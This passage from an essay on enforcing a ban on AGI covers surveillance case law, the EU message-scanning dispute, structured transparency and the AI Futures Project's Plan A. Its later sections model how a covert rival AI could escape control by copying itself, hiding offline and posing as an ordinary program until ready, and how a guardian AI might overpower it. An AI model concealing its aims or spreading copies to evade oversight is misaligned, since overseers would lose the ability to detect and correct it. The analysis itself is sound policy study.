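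The best causal evidence comes from a far harsher system, the East German Stasi, which recruited informants at different rates in different districts. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring, otherwise similar places on either side of district borders. Long after reunification, people in places that had had more informants trusted one another less, earned less and were less likely to run a business. But a Stasi informant might be a colleague or a friend, so much of the lost trust may come from personal betrayal, which monitoring by software does not involve.

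Penney now expects AI to increase the chilling effect. Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes an article in which Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that mass surveillance by AI would hold back social progress. The article draws on Penney's new book, *Chilling Effects*. Penney argues that people who are watched conform to what they think others expect, even when they face no legal danger. Bostrom shares the concern and thinks people who feel permanently "on the record" might become blander and more guarded.

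If that explanation is right, the loss would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the ideas people never mentioned. It would also affect work on AI. A programmer worried about a visit from investigators might not download an open model or read a paper on training methods, and programmers like this discover some of the faults in existing systems.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that the measured effects are modest, and that a fall of a quarter in the readership of some encyclopaedia articles is worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. But those readers were reacting to a revelation about distant agencies that very rarely acted on what they collected. An AGI enforcer would have to act often, so it might deter people more.

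### The legal tests

Courts would have to decide whether a government may monitor people it does not suspect. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with either only if a law permits it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Judges ask whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the interference is proportionate, meaning that what it achieves justifies the harm.

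In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, provided that safeguards apply at every stage. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and others must supervise it while it runs and review it afterwards. The United Kingdom lost because a minister had authorised the interception and because the warrant applications did not state what kinds of search terms analysts would use.

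In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging companies to store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. When the services sought the messages of six terrorism suspects on Telegram, the company said it could not decrypt them without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held the decryption requirement disproportionate for that reason. Requiring a backdoor in every encrypted drive to find a few covert AI projects would face the same objection.

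The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that police generally need a warrant for such records, even though they belong to the phone company. The majority kept an older rule that gives people little protection for ordinary business records, such as bank records. An American enforcer could therefore probably collect records of chip sales and rentals fairly freely. A continuous record of what someone does on a computer at home is much more like the location data, and would be harder to get without a warrant.

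Restricting the publication of training methods may also restrict speech, because code can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a government licence. A federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that source code is a means of expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could. Another appeals court took a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

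Neither case gives anyone a right to train a dangerous model. Courts treat running a program as conduct. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting software that broke DVD copy protection, because of what the software did. Governments have also blocked publication for national security reasons. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The article's writer, Howard Morland, thought secrecy itself was dangerous, and Bostrom quotes his complaint that letting a few experts declare topics off-limits protects the nuclear establishment.

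An international agreement would not remove these limits. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the American government from the Bill of Rights.

Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that EU and US law both take the size of the threat into account. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that governments may make companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not the contents, while the country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. In 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks that searched for drugs, but said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. If judges believed that a covert AGI might kill everyone, they might allow extensive monitoring.

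These exceptions suit temporary emergencies. The European one is limited in time and requires a threat that a court can examine, whereas a ban on AGI might last for decades, and experts disagree about the danger. A roadblock also delays drivers for only a few minutes on one road. Judges would be more likely to accept monitoring of chip sales and licensed researchers, followed by searches with a warrant, than continuous monitoring of every home computer.

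### Europe's dispute over scanning messages

The European Union has been debating since 2022 whether to search the private messages of people who are not suspected of a crime. The European Commission wanted courts or other independent authorities to be able to order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material. The plan, which opponents call Chat Control, is the closest current precedent for searching everyone's devices, and it is disputed even though almost everyone condemns the crime it targets.

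An order under the EU's draft child sexual abuse (CSA) Regulation would have covered every user of a service for up to 24 months. The EU Council Legal Service's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023), written for the member states' governments, readily accepted the draft's aim but found it too vague. The draft did not specify the technology that companies would use or how many errors would be acceptable. A law on AI research would have both problems, and would also have to define a new training method. EDRi's *Council poised to endorse mass surveillance as official position for CSA Regulation* reports that the Legal Service saw "a serious risk" that judges would find the plan compromised the essence of the right to privacy. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure that compromises the essence of a right is unlawful however good its purpose.

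A legal opinion by Vajda (2023) also concluded that the detection orders would probably infringe the Charter. The European Commission (2023) replied that a national court would have to assess each order carefully before issuing it. But the Commission would not guarantee that the orders were lawful, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission cannot conclude “with absolute certainty” that detection orders are compatible*.

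Companies may meanwhile scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) reports that the EU law allowing this lapsed on 3 April 2026, despite protests from more than 245 organisations. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that governments adopted a replacement in July, which is valid until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. A similar gap between laws would be serious for an AGI enforcer, because in that time the owner of 16 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²² operations, six times what MIRI's draft allows without approval.

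Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. The main disagreement is that the European Parliament wants monitoring only of specific targets and with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the Council, which represents the governments, do not (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover three kinds of content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Each kind of content has a rough counterpart in AI.

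| What the software looks for | How it decides | Counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Compares them with a database of confirmed images | Copies of a banned model or of published forbidden code |
| New abuse images | Judges an image it has never seen | An unpublished training method |
| Adults approaching children for abuse | Interprets a conversation | Messages between people planning a covert project |

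Software is good at recognising copies of known files, so an enforcer could use it to slow the spread of a dangerous model. But a covert researcher's discovery would be new, and software is less reliable at detecting new material. More than 500 scientists warned in 2025 that no machine-learning system can detect unknown abuse images without making many errors, according to *‘Danger to Democracy’* by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the EU's plan to scan private messages for such images. A forbidden optimiser would be much harder to recognise than an abuse image.

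Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December 2026 that negotiators had not yet agreed on important points, with talks due to end on 8 December. They had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but a leaked Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association fears that companies could then scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter of protest.

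Child protection groups also have a strong case. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) argues that without voluntary detection, children will suffer harm that companies could have prevented. These victims exist now, and investigators can count the images. Supporters of a ban on AGI would have to persuade people to accept monitoring for a harm that has not happened, using software that makes more mistakes.

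### Who would hold the key

A system that can find a covert AI researcher can also find a dissident, a journalist's source or the organiser of a strike. Bostrom calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He accepts that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a world government ruled by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

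The economist Bryan Caplan made the fullest version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He observed that totalitarian states have tended to soften when a leader died and successors no longer believed in the system. Free neighbouring countries also showed people under totalitarian rule that life could be better. Surveillance technology makes resistance harder, longer lives would delay succession, and a world government would leave no free countries for comparison. Caplan therefore worried that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to create the conditions for permanent tyranny.

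He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one. If a thousand years of tyranny would be half as bad as human extinction, then on these rough guesses a monitoring system that needed a world government would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 12 percentage points to be worth having.

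In the earlier starting case of 600 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, unenforced bans almost always fail, so monitoring could easily pass that test if every success were fatal. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance, the total risk would be about 6%, and even perfect monitoring would fail the test. A US-Chinese coalition would be less dangerous than a world government by Caplan's reasoning, because the two countries would remain rivals. They might still agree to help each other stay in power.

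A guardian AI would remove the obstacles to tyranny that Caplan relied on. It would not die, so there would be no succession, and it would need few human helpers. The Stasi had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 East Germans, and a regime that depends on so many people is in danger when they stop obeying. Goertzel limited his proposed AI Nanny to 200 years and forbade it to do what a strong majority would oppose, but both protections depend on its goals being right.

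American experience supports Bostrom's reply that a system built carefully in calm times may prevent a worse one built in a crisis. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA's telephone records programme within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it ran in secret without court approval until 2006.

But the reply assumes that the careful system would survive the crisis. A frightened government might remove the system's safeguards, and it would already have cameras and databases that would otherwise take years to build. Singapore's ministers promised in 2020 that a Covid-19 contact-tracing app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. Singapore at least debated the issue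 publicly, but an enforcer that kept its search criteria secret could avoid such a debate.

Bostrom also says that protection against threats like his easy nukes might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. That position is coherent for someone who thinks the danger is likely and close. But if covert AGI on private computers is unlikely for decades, building the system now means accepting the political risk long before there is any benefit.

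### Revealing only what the enforcer needs

Engineers may be able to reduce the risk by controlling who learns what. Bostrom calls this structured transparency, an approach that Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues set out in a 2020 paper. The aim is to answer a searcher's question without revealing anything else, whereas an ordinary search shows the searcher everything. Both sides should also be able to check that the answer is honest.

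For AI research, it might work like this:

1. The enforcer publishes a program that checks for forbidden training methods.
2. The program runs inside a sealed part of the researcher's computer, which neither side can read.
3. It reports only whether it found a violation, and of what kind.
4. The computer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the published program on the right files.
5. Opening the files requires keys held by several independent bodies.

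The third step resembles the automated code review that Scher suggests for AI companies. On a private computer, it would also hide diaries and medical records. The fourth step is difficult because proving that the program checked one folder does not prove that the owner has no others.

The last step is to divide control over the files among several bodies. If five bodies each had a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands, and opening files required any three of them to agree, the chance of abuse would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single body. This assumes the bodies fail independently. If one ruling party appoints all five, the chance returns to 10%. Placing them in rival countries would help, but rivals could also block an urgent search.

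Apple designed a system of this kind in 2021 to find known child abuse images on iPhones. The phone would compare photographs with a list of digital fingerprints, which would include only fingerprints supplied by child protection organisations in at least two countries. Apple could not decrypt anything until an account had about 30 matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from existing phones and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the system and later abandoned it.

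That autumn 14 security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a critique of scanning on users' devices. Their main objection is that phone owners cannot control what the scanner searches for. A scanner built to find abuse images can search for political leaflets if someone changes its list of targets, and because that list has to be secret, outsiders may never find out. The researchers describe the result as bulk interception spread over everyone's devices. Criminals can also study the scanner on their own phones until they learn how to avoid it.

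The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* disputes some of scientists' claims about such scanning. It calls the comparison with spyware false because scanning a file doesn't give outsiders access to the device, and it points out that Apple already uses similar software to detect sensitive photographs. Both points are fair, but Apple's software warns the user and doesn't notify any authority, so it avoids most of what the security researchers object to.

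Their objection about evasion is especially damaging for a ban on AGI, because the enforcer would most need to find skilled programmers, who could disable the scanner or use an old computer that never had one. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to outlaw computers without scanners and then search for them. Until it succeeded, the system would mostly inspect people who obeyed the law.

Structured transparency suits licensed laboratories much better than individuals. Laboratories have a fixed number of machines, inspectors can visit them, and staff who refuse the monitoring software lose permission to do the work. Structured transparency makes monitoring known organisations more acceptable, but it does not solve the problem of the unknown person working at home.

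### Whether being watched by a machine is less intrusive

Most of these designs assume that people lose less privacy when only software reads their files. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that machines cannot invade privacy just by collecting and sorting data, because no conscious being learns anything. Billions of people let spam filters read their email without feeling watched.

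American law partly supports this view. The Supreme Court ruled in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that police may lead a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop without any suspicion of drugs, since the dog reveals only the presence of something illegal. Justice David Souter objected in dissent that no drug dog is infallible. A scanner for forbidden research would also make mistakes, and every false alarm would expose lawful work to a human investigator. The court has also given homes more protection than cars. It held in 2001 that police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house.

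In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights said that interference with privacy grows as intercepted data passes from automatic collection and filtering to examination by an analyst. But automatic filtering also interferes with privacy. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders* concludes from EU case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential messages affects the essence of the right to privacy. According to the law firm Wiggin, the EU's data protection supervisor also considers automated analysis of everyone's text messages disproportionate.

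The spam filter suggests why people disagree. Its mistakes send messages to the wrong folder, so nobody changes what they write because of it. People censor themselves when being noticed has consequences, as it does when a machine can summon the police, even if no human is reading. Using a machine does prevent some harms, such as an officer who gossips, blackmails someone or watches for pleasure, but it also removes the limit that the need for human labour used to place on surveillance.

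Posner's argument is weakest when applied to a guardian AI. The computers he described sorted data so that a person could decide what to do, and the privacy loss began with that person. A guardian AI would read the files, judge whether their owner was building a rival AI and act on that judgment. No person would have seen the files, and the owner might have no one to appeal to.

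## How much monitoring the mandate requires

Whether an enforcer has to read private files depends on what the ban must achieve and how long it must last. The table describes five levels of intrusion, each including those above it.

| Level | What the enforcer monitors | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Chip factories and data centres | Chip makers and data-centre operators |
| 2. Customer records | Who buys AI chips or rents computing power | Businesses, universities and a few enthusiasts |
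| 3. Expert monitoring | The jobs, work and contacts of people with the skills | Tens of thousands of people |
| 4. Computer scanning | Files and programs on every general-purpose computer | Nearly everyone who owns a computer |
| 5. Continuous observation | What people do all day, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Everyone |

Registration, customer records and expert monitoring are targeted. Scanning and continuous observation are universal.

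### Four variables that set the level

The minimum hardware a dangerous system needs determines where an enforcer can find a project, because smaller projects leave fewer traces. Better methods keep lowering that minimum, so the enforcer of a ten-year ban has to be able to find projects that use only the minimum hardware of the tenth year. Under an indefinite ban, the enforcer has to keep finding projects as the minimum falls further.

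Tolerated risk is the chance of failure the enforcer accepts over the whole period. The remaining variable is the time between a visible sign of a rival AI and irreversible harm. The enforcer can wait for the sign if it would then have years to respond, but if it would have only hours, it has to find the project before the project finishes.

The earlier calculation of expected successes, kTq(1 − d), counted every finished rival as a failure of the ban. It assumed k attempts a year for T years, each with a chance q of succeeding if undetected, and a chance d that the enforcer finds an attempt in time. Suppose the enforcer can also stop a share c of finished rivals before they do irreversible harm. The expected number that escape is then

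E = kTq(1 − d)(1 − c)

and the chance that at least one escapes is about 1 − e^(−E). The mandate requires the lowest level of monitoring whose d keeps that chance within the tolerated risk.

The table covers four cases, all with illustrative inputs. The short chip treaty has one attempt a year with a 5% chance of success, the long ban has 20 attempts with a 0.1% chance, and the other two cases have 1,000 attempts with a 0.1% chance.

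| | Short chip treaty | Long ban | Patient guardian | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum hardware at the end | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s | One graphics card | One graphics card |
| Duration | 15 years | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Tolerated risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |
| Time from visible sign to irreversible harm | Months | Months | Years | Hours |
| Successes without enforcement | 0.75 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
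| Share stopped late (c) | 50% | 50% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Early detection needed (d) | 72% | 79% | None | 100% |
| Level required | 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 5 |

Under the short chip treaty, a violator needs about $30 million of specialised hardware. A register of data centres might miss this hardware, because 1,000 chips fit into an ordinary building. Customer records, however, could plausibly reveal 72% of such projects.

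The long ban has to deal with groups of 16 chips, and people bought many of those chips before anyone kept records. As long as the research takes rare skills, the enforcer can make up for the unrecorded chips by monitoring experts, but only if most of the capable people are on its list.

The patient guardian faces far more attempts, and without early detection it would have to deal with about 50 finished rivals. It still doesn't need to monitor home computers, because it stops 499 of every 500 rivals after they appear and so only needs to watch for outward signs.

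The strict ban faces the same attempts but cannot stop a finished rival. It therefore needs to detect every attempt early, which no system can do, though continuous observation comes closest. Accepting a 10% risk would still require detecting 99.8% of attempts early. Scanning every computer would miss too many if 5% of projects ran on old machines that the scanner never reached. It would then meet the 10% target only if the enforcer could also stop 96% of finished rivals.

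A blocking mandate requires universal monitoring when consumer hardware becomes sufficient to build AGI before the mandate ends, many people try to build it, and the enforcer cannot reliably stop a rival AGI once it is built. Tolerating some risk reduces the monitoring required much less than making any one of these three conditions false.

### Plan A stops at the lower levels

The most detailed proposal for avoiding universal monitoring is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China but does not predict one. In its scenario, a deal in 2029 delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

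*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains the deal. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then locate existing chips from data centres' electricity use and manufacturers' customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. The plan projects that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced this way. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

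That leaves 1.5% of chips in unknown hands. According to Alexander, the authors estimate that a government using them in secret would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a best guess that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. *Plan A* estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If Larsen's rule extends that far, a year's work at full speed would take the project about 14 years, or 6 to 22 years across his interval. Larsen says the estimate is substantially uncertain and that members of the team had different intuitions.

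The paper estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Politics is a much greater concern, with about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then.

They conclude that a covert project would not be worth the trouble for China. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might gain from the deal even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This possibility is a good reason to expect more attempts, though it does not make each attempt more likely to succeed.

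#### How long untracked computers stay too weak

The 10% estimate is for a government with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips. While compute remains the obstacle, someone with 16 chips has a much smaller chance, so Plan A can mostly ignore individuals. But Alexander writes that deals like Plan A become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping technical progress completely might take measures that seem authoritarian, so Plan A is meant to finish before hardware reaches that point.

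It may not have enough time. Under the earlier starting assumptions, 16 H100s become enough for a dangerous system before 2040, and so does a single graphics card. 16 H100s would remain insufficient until 2040 only if methods improved by less than about 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold. If methods kept improving threefold a year until 2030, when Plan A's controls would be in place, the limit for the following decade would be about 1.6-fold a year.

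Plan A tries to slow the improvement of methods and relies on additional compute for most progress. But it also requires companies to publish their AI research, which helps anyone working in secret. In 2031 of the scenario, for example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and people worry that it would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. The American and Chinese leaders eventually agree to ban the technique, but by then companies all over the world have noticed it.

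Smuggling is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and would be enough for about 41,000 groups of 16 chips. Tracking should work better under Plan A, because both governments would be trying to find the chips. Still, these chips disappeared from American records despite American export controls.

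Plan A expects that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors, will reassure each side that the other has no covert project. Testing officials and scientists with lie detectors would add monitoring of experts to the deal. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that critics say AI analysis of speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and would compound errors.

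#### Changing the chips instead of scanning them

Plan A also considers what to do if ordinary phones and computers become a problem. If production were on course to roughly double, governments could cap the number of AI-capable consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax. They could also require chips to be redesigned so that they cannot train AI, and allow unlimited sales of the redesigned chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise describes modified hardware as a way to monitor and control AI, alongside control over where chips go.

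Both measures apply to factories, so the enforcer would not need to look inside anyone's computer. If they worked, they could replace the scanning of new devices. However, the proposed trigger is the number of devices, and better AI methods could make the existing number dangerous. Redesigning new chips would also leave billions of old ones in use.

Owners might remove the restrictions too. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, hoping to leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had a program that removed the limit from most of the others. An AI restriction built deep into the chip might last longer, but it would also have to distinguish training from the similar mathematics that games use.

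### Whether Plan A is ordinary industrial regulation

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's chip rules resemble existing regulation of other industries. Chip factories, large customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work.

Alexander compares Plan A's regulation of the chip industry with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, guard their stock and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. The system causes paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people do not feel oppressed by it. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American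 industries in regulatory burden. It might raise chip prices by a few percent, but the price of a given amount of computing power falls by much more than that each year.

Alexander adds that people already live with more surveillance than they notice. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chip makers to verify their customers' identities and to prove that those customers verify the identities of their own customers. Banks monitor ordinary payments. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Alexander accepts two real drawbacks, a possible temporary tax on consumer chips and a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030.

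His comparison with medicines works well as long as only factories can make the product. American drug law became more intrusive when people learned to make methamphetamine at home from cold medicine. Since 2006, buyers of medicines containing pseudoephedrine, the key ingredient, have had to show identification and sign a log. If people could build AGI from ordinary computers, governments would face the same pressure to extend the rules to customers.

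#### Monitoring a data centre can expose everyone who uses it

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the data-centre rules could themselves produce mass surveillance. The plan would let governments monitor computation in readable form through optical taps on data-centre cables. If people use AI to run their businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, anyone who can read what data centres process can read nearly everything.

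Plan A includes a privacy protection under which companies delete consumers' requests instead of storing them, but it is guaranteed for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A further 100 million would have partial protection and up to 100 billion would have none, so only about one in a million would be fully protected. People also could not avoid the monitored data centres by running an advanced new model at home, because nobody would be allowed to release one.

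This objection reveals a weakness in the five levels, which measure intrusion by where the enforcer looks. A data centre sounds much less private than a bedroom, but if most people's thinking passes through data centres, registering and inspecting them could reveal more about those people than scanning their laptops.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much wider privacy protection. He also argued that surveillance would be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. The first reply is stronger because it suggests that a ban does not need the most worrying part of the design.

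Another participant doubted that governments would keep the protection, because for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and they have a reason to prefer it. Kokotajlo accepts that governments could drop the privacy rules but points out that they could do so under the other plans too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called the result "real-time universal monitoring of all compute" and considered it at least as frightening as superintelligence.

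#### Monitoring chips may be too little

Other critics want more control. One reader, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find and publish a way to build AGI on modest hardware. The reader would give advanced knowledge only to researchers with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime. This proposal would involve monitoring experts' activities from the start.

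Kokotajlo answered that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce that harm. A further exchange raised the harder problem that the American and Chinese governments could each run superintelligences without the other knowing if they shared a very efficient method and kept it from everyone else. The reader agreed that secrecy would mainly buy time, and expected human extinction within three years of the method's discovery even if only the two governments had it.

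Another commenter preferred to limit chips heavily and let research continue, and thought this could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. If so, that is a reason to put strict rules on chip factories rather than on researchers. But limits on factories will no longer be enough if someone finds a way to build AGI with a graphics card during that time.

### Waiting until a rival shows itself

The argument for monitoring individuals assumes that nobody can safely stop a rival AGI once it exists. That is probably true for a human coalition facing a superintelligence, but it may be wrong for a guardian AI that is already far more capable than the rival.

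A new AI on a small computer, however intelligent it was, would have to obtain chips, money, electricity or people's help to threaten the world. A guardian could watch for unusual purchases, break-ins to data centres and orders for dangerous biological materials. The guardian would not need to read everyone's files, and could act only when it found one of these signs.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A guardian with such an advantage could allow a rival to start and still defeat it. How long the advantage lasts depends mostly on how fast the rival improves. Bostrom describes takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), or fast (minutes to days).

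Suppose the guardian is L times as capable as the rival when the first sign appears. If the rival's capability doubles every D days and the guardian's stays the same, the rival catches up after

W = D × log₂(L)

| Rival doubles every | Guardian 1,000 times ahead | Guardian 1,000,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Month | 10 months | 20 months |
| Day | 10 days | 20 days |
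| Hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |

Making the lead a thousand times larger only doubles the available time, while slowing the rival from one doubling a day to one a month multiplies that time by 30. A guardian that kept improving could preserve its lead, but its designers might forbid this for safety, as Goertzel did in his proposal for an AI Nanny that would not rapidly alter its own intelligence.

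Controls on chips can make it easier to intervene late. A rival that starts on one graphics card may find better methods, but it will eventually need more hardware. If guarded data centres hold nearly all large groups of chips, the rival has to break into one or gather many small computers, which takes time and leaves evidence. Registration and customer records therefore remain useful even after they can no longer prevent someone from building AGI.

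Copying makes late action much harder. If the rival has m copies of itself and the guardian has an independent 99% chance of finding each one in time, the chance of finding them all is 0.99ᵐ. That is 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100 and practically zero for 1,000. Someone could also store a copy offline, where it would do nothing suspicious until they started it.

The amount of monitoring required also depends on the balance between offence and defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that as both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. With software, for example, a little more effort helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but enough effort lets defenders find nearly all the flaws first. A guardian with huge resources could invest enough in cybersecurity to reach that point. It would have more trouble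 defending against an engineered disease, which a weaker opponent may need to release only once.

The guardian must also recognise the sign. An author's comment below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which radar can detect in flight. The nearest equivalent for an AI takeoff might be a panel of experts who rarely agree. A guardian might judge better than the panel, but a capable rival would have reason to look like an ordinary program until it was ready. Any time it spent improving before the first sign would reduce L.

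Late action therefore works against a rival that grows slowly, has few copies and faces strong defences. It fails if the rival improves within hours, spreads before anyone notices or has access to a weapon that no defence can stop. Nobody knows which situation a covert AGI would create. A cautious enforcer would not rely on late action alone, but even if late action stopped only 90% of finished rivals, the enforcer could miss ten times as many projects at the same risk.

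With late action, people keep more privacy but must accept living under a machine that can overpower any person, company or government at short notice. If it wrongly classified a harmless AI as dangerous, it could destroy years of lawful work, and nobody could stop it.

Plan A eventually leads to a similar arrangement. Around 2040, once the governments are very certain that some AIs share human aims, they give these AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. By then, the deal's limits on hardware would be close to failing. If dangerous AI could run on small computers, safety would depend on the trusted AIs being strong enough to handle whatever people built.

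### Two conclusions from the strict case

If small computers are enough to build AGI, late action fails, and the mandate permits no risk, then any monitoring short of continuous observation leaves a risk that the mandate forbids. A reader could therefore accept continuous observation because no risk is acceptable, or reject the zero-risk mandate because continuous observation is unacceptable. The argument gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

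Even continuous observation would not reduce the risk to zero, because software makes mistakes, officers take bribes, and some people would find places without cameras. No enforcer could therefore carry out the zero-risk mandate if it were taken literally. Its defenders can ask for the lowest achievable risk instead, but they then have to count the dangers that observation creates, such as a permanent tyranny.

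Scher and colleagues at MIRI would not tolerate a single breakout to superintelligence, but they also object to monitoring consumer computers. If their restrictions on research failed to keep those computers harmless, they would have to either accept the risk of a breakout or support monitoring.

#### A mandate that accepts some risk

A government could instead set a limit on risk, such as a 10% chance of an unstoppable rival over 15 years, and choose the least intrusive monitoring that meets it. The law might require registration and customer records, allow expert monitoring only for listed people and under independent supervision, and prohibit computer scanning and continuous observation. Independent researchers could regularly test how much hardware a dangerous system needs. If their estimate fell below a set level, legislators would have to decide whether to change the limits, after being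 informed of the drawbacks.

Such a mandate can rely on deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model by the computer scientists Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell to agreements on AI. In this model, violators who need to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds their expected gain. For example, a company that would gain $1 billion by cheating and lose $10 billion if caught has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection is above 10%. This reasoning applies much better to companies and governments, which have a lot to lose, than to determined individuals.

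This mandate still allows a 10% chance of an unstoppable rival. If such a rival killed everyone, a 10% chance would mean 800 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. The 10% limit also has to cover the ban's whole duration. Renewing the mandate twice, with a fresh 10% each time, would bring the total risk to 27%.

Supporters can reply that every choice carries some risk. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, even Plan A carries about a 15% chance of catastrophe, but he recommends it because he expects an uncontrolled race to be far more dangerous. The summary puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something similar at only 5–20%. A ban that required continuous observation would presumably have even less support.

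#### A mandate that expires

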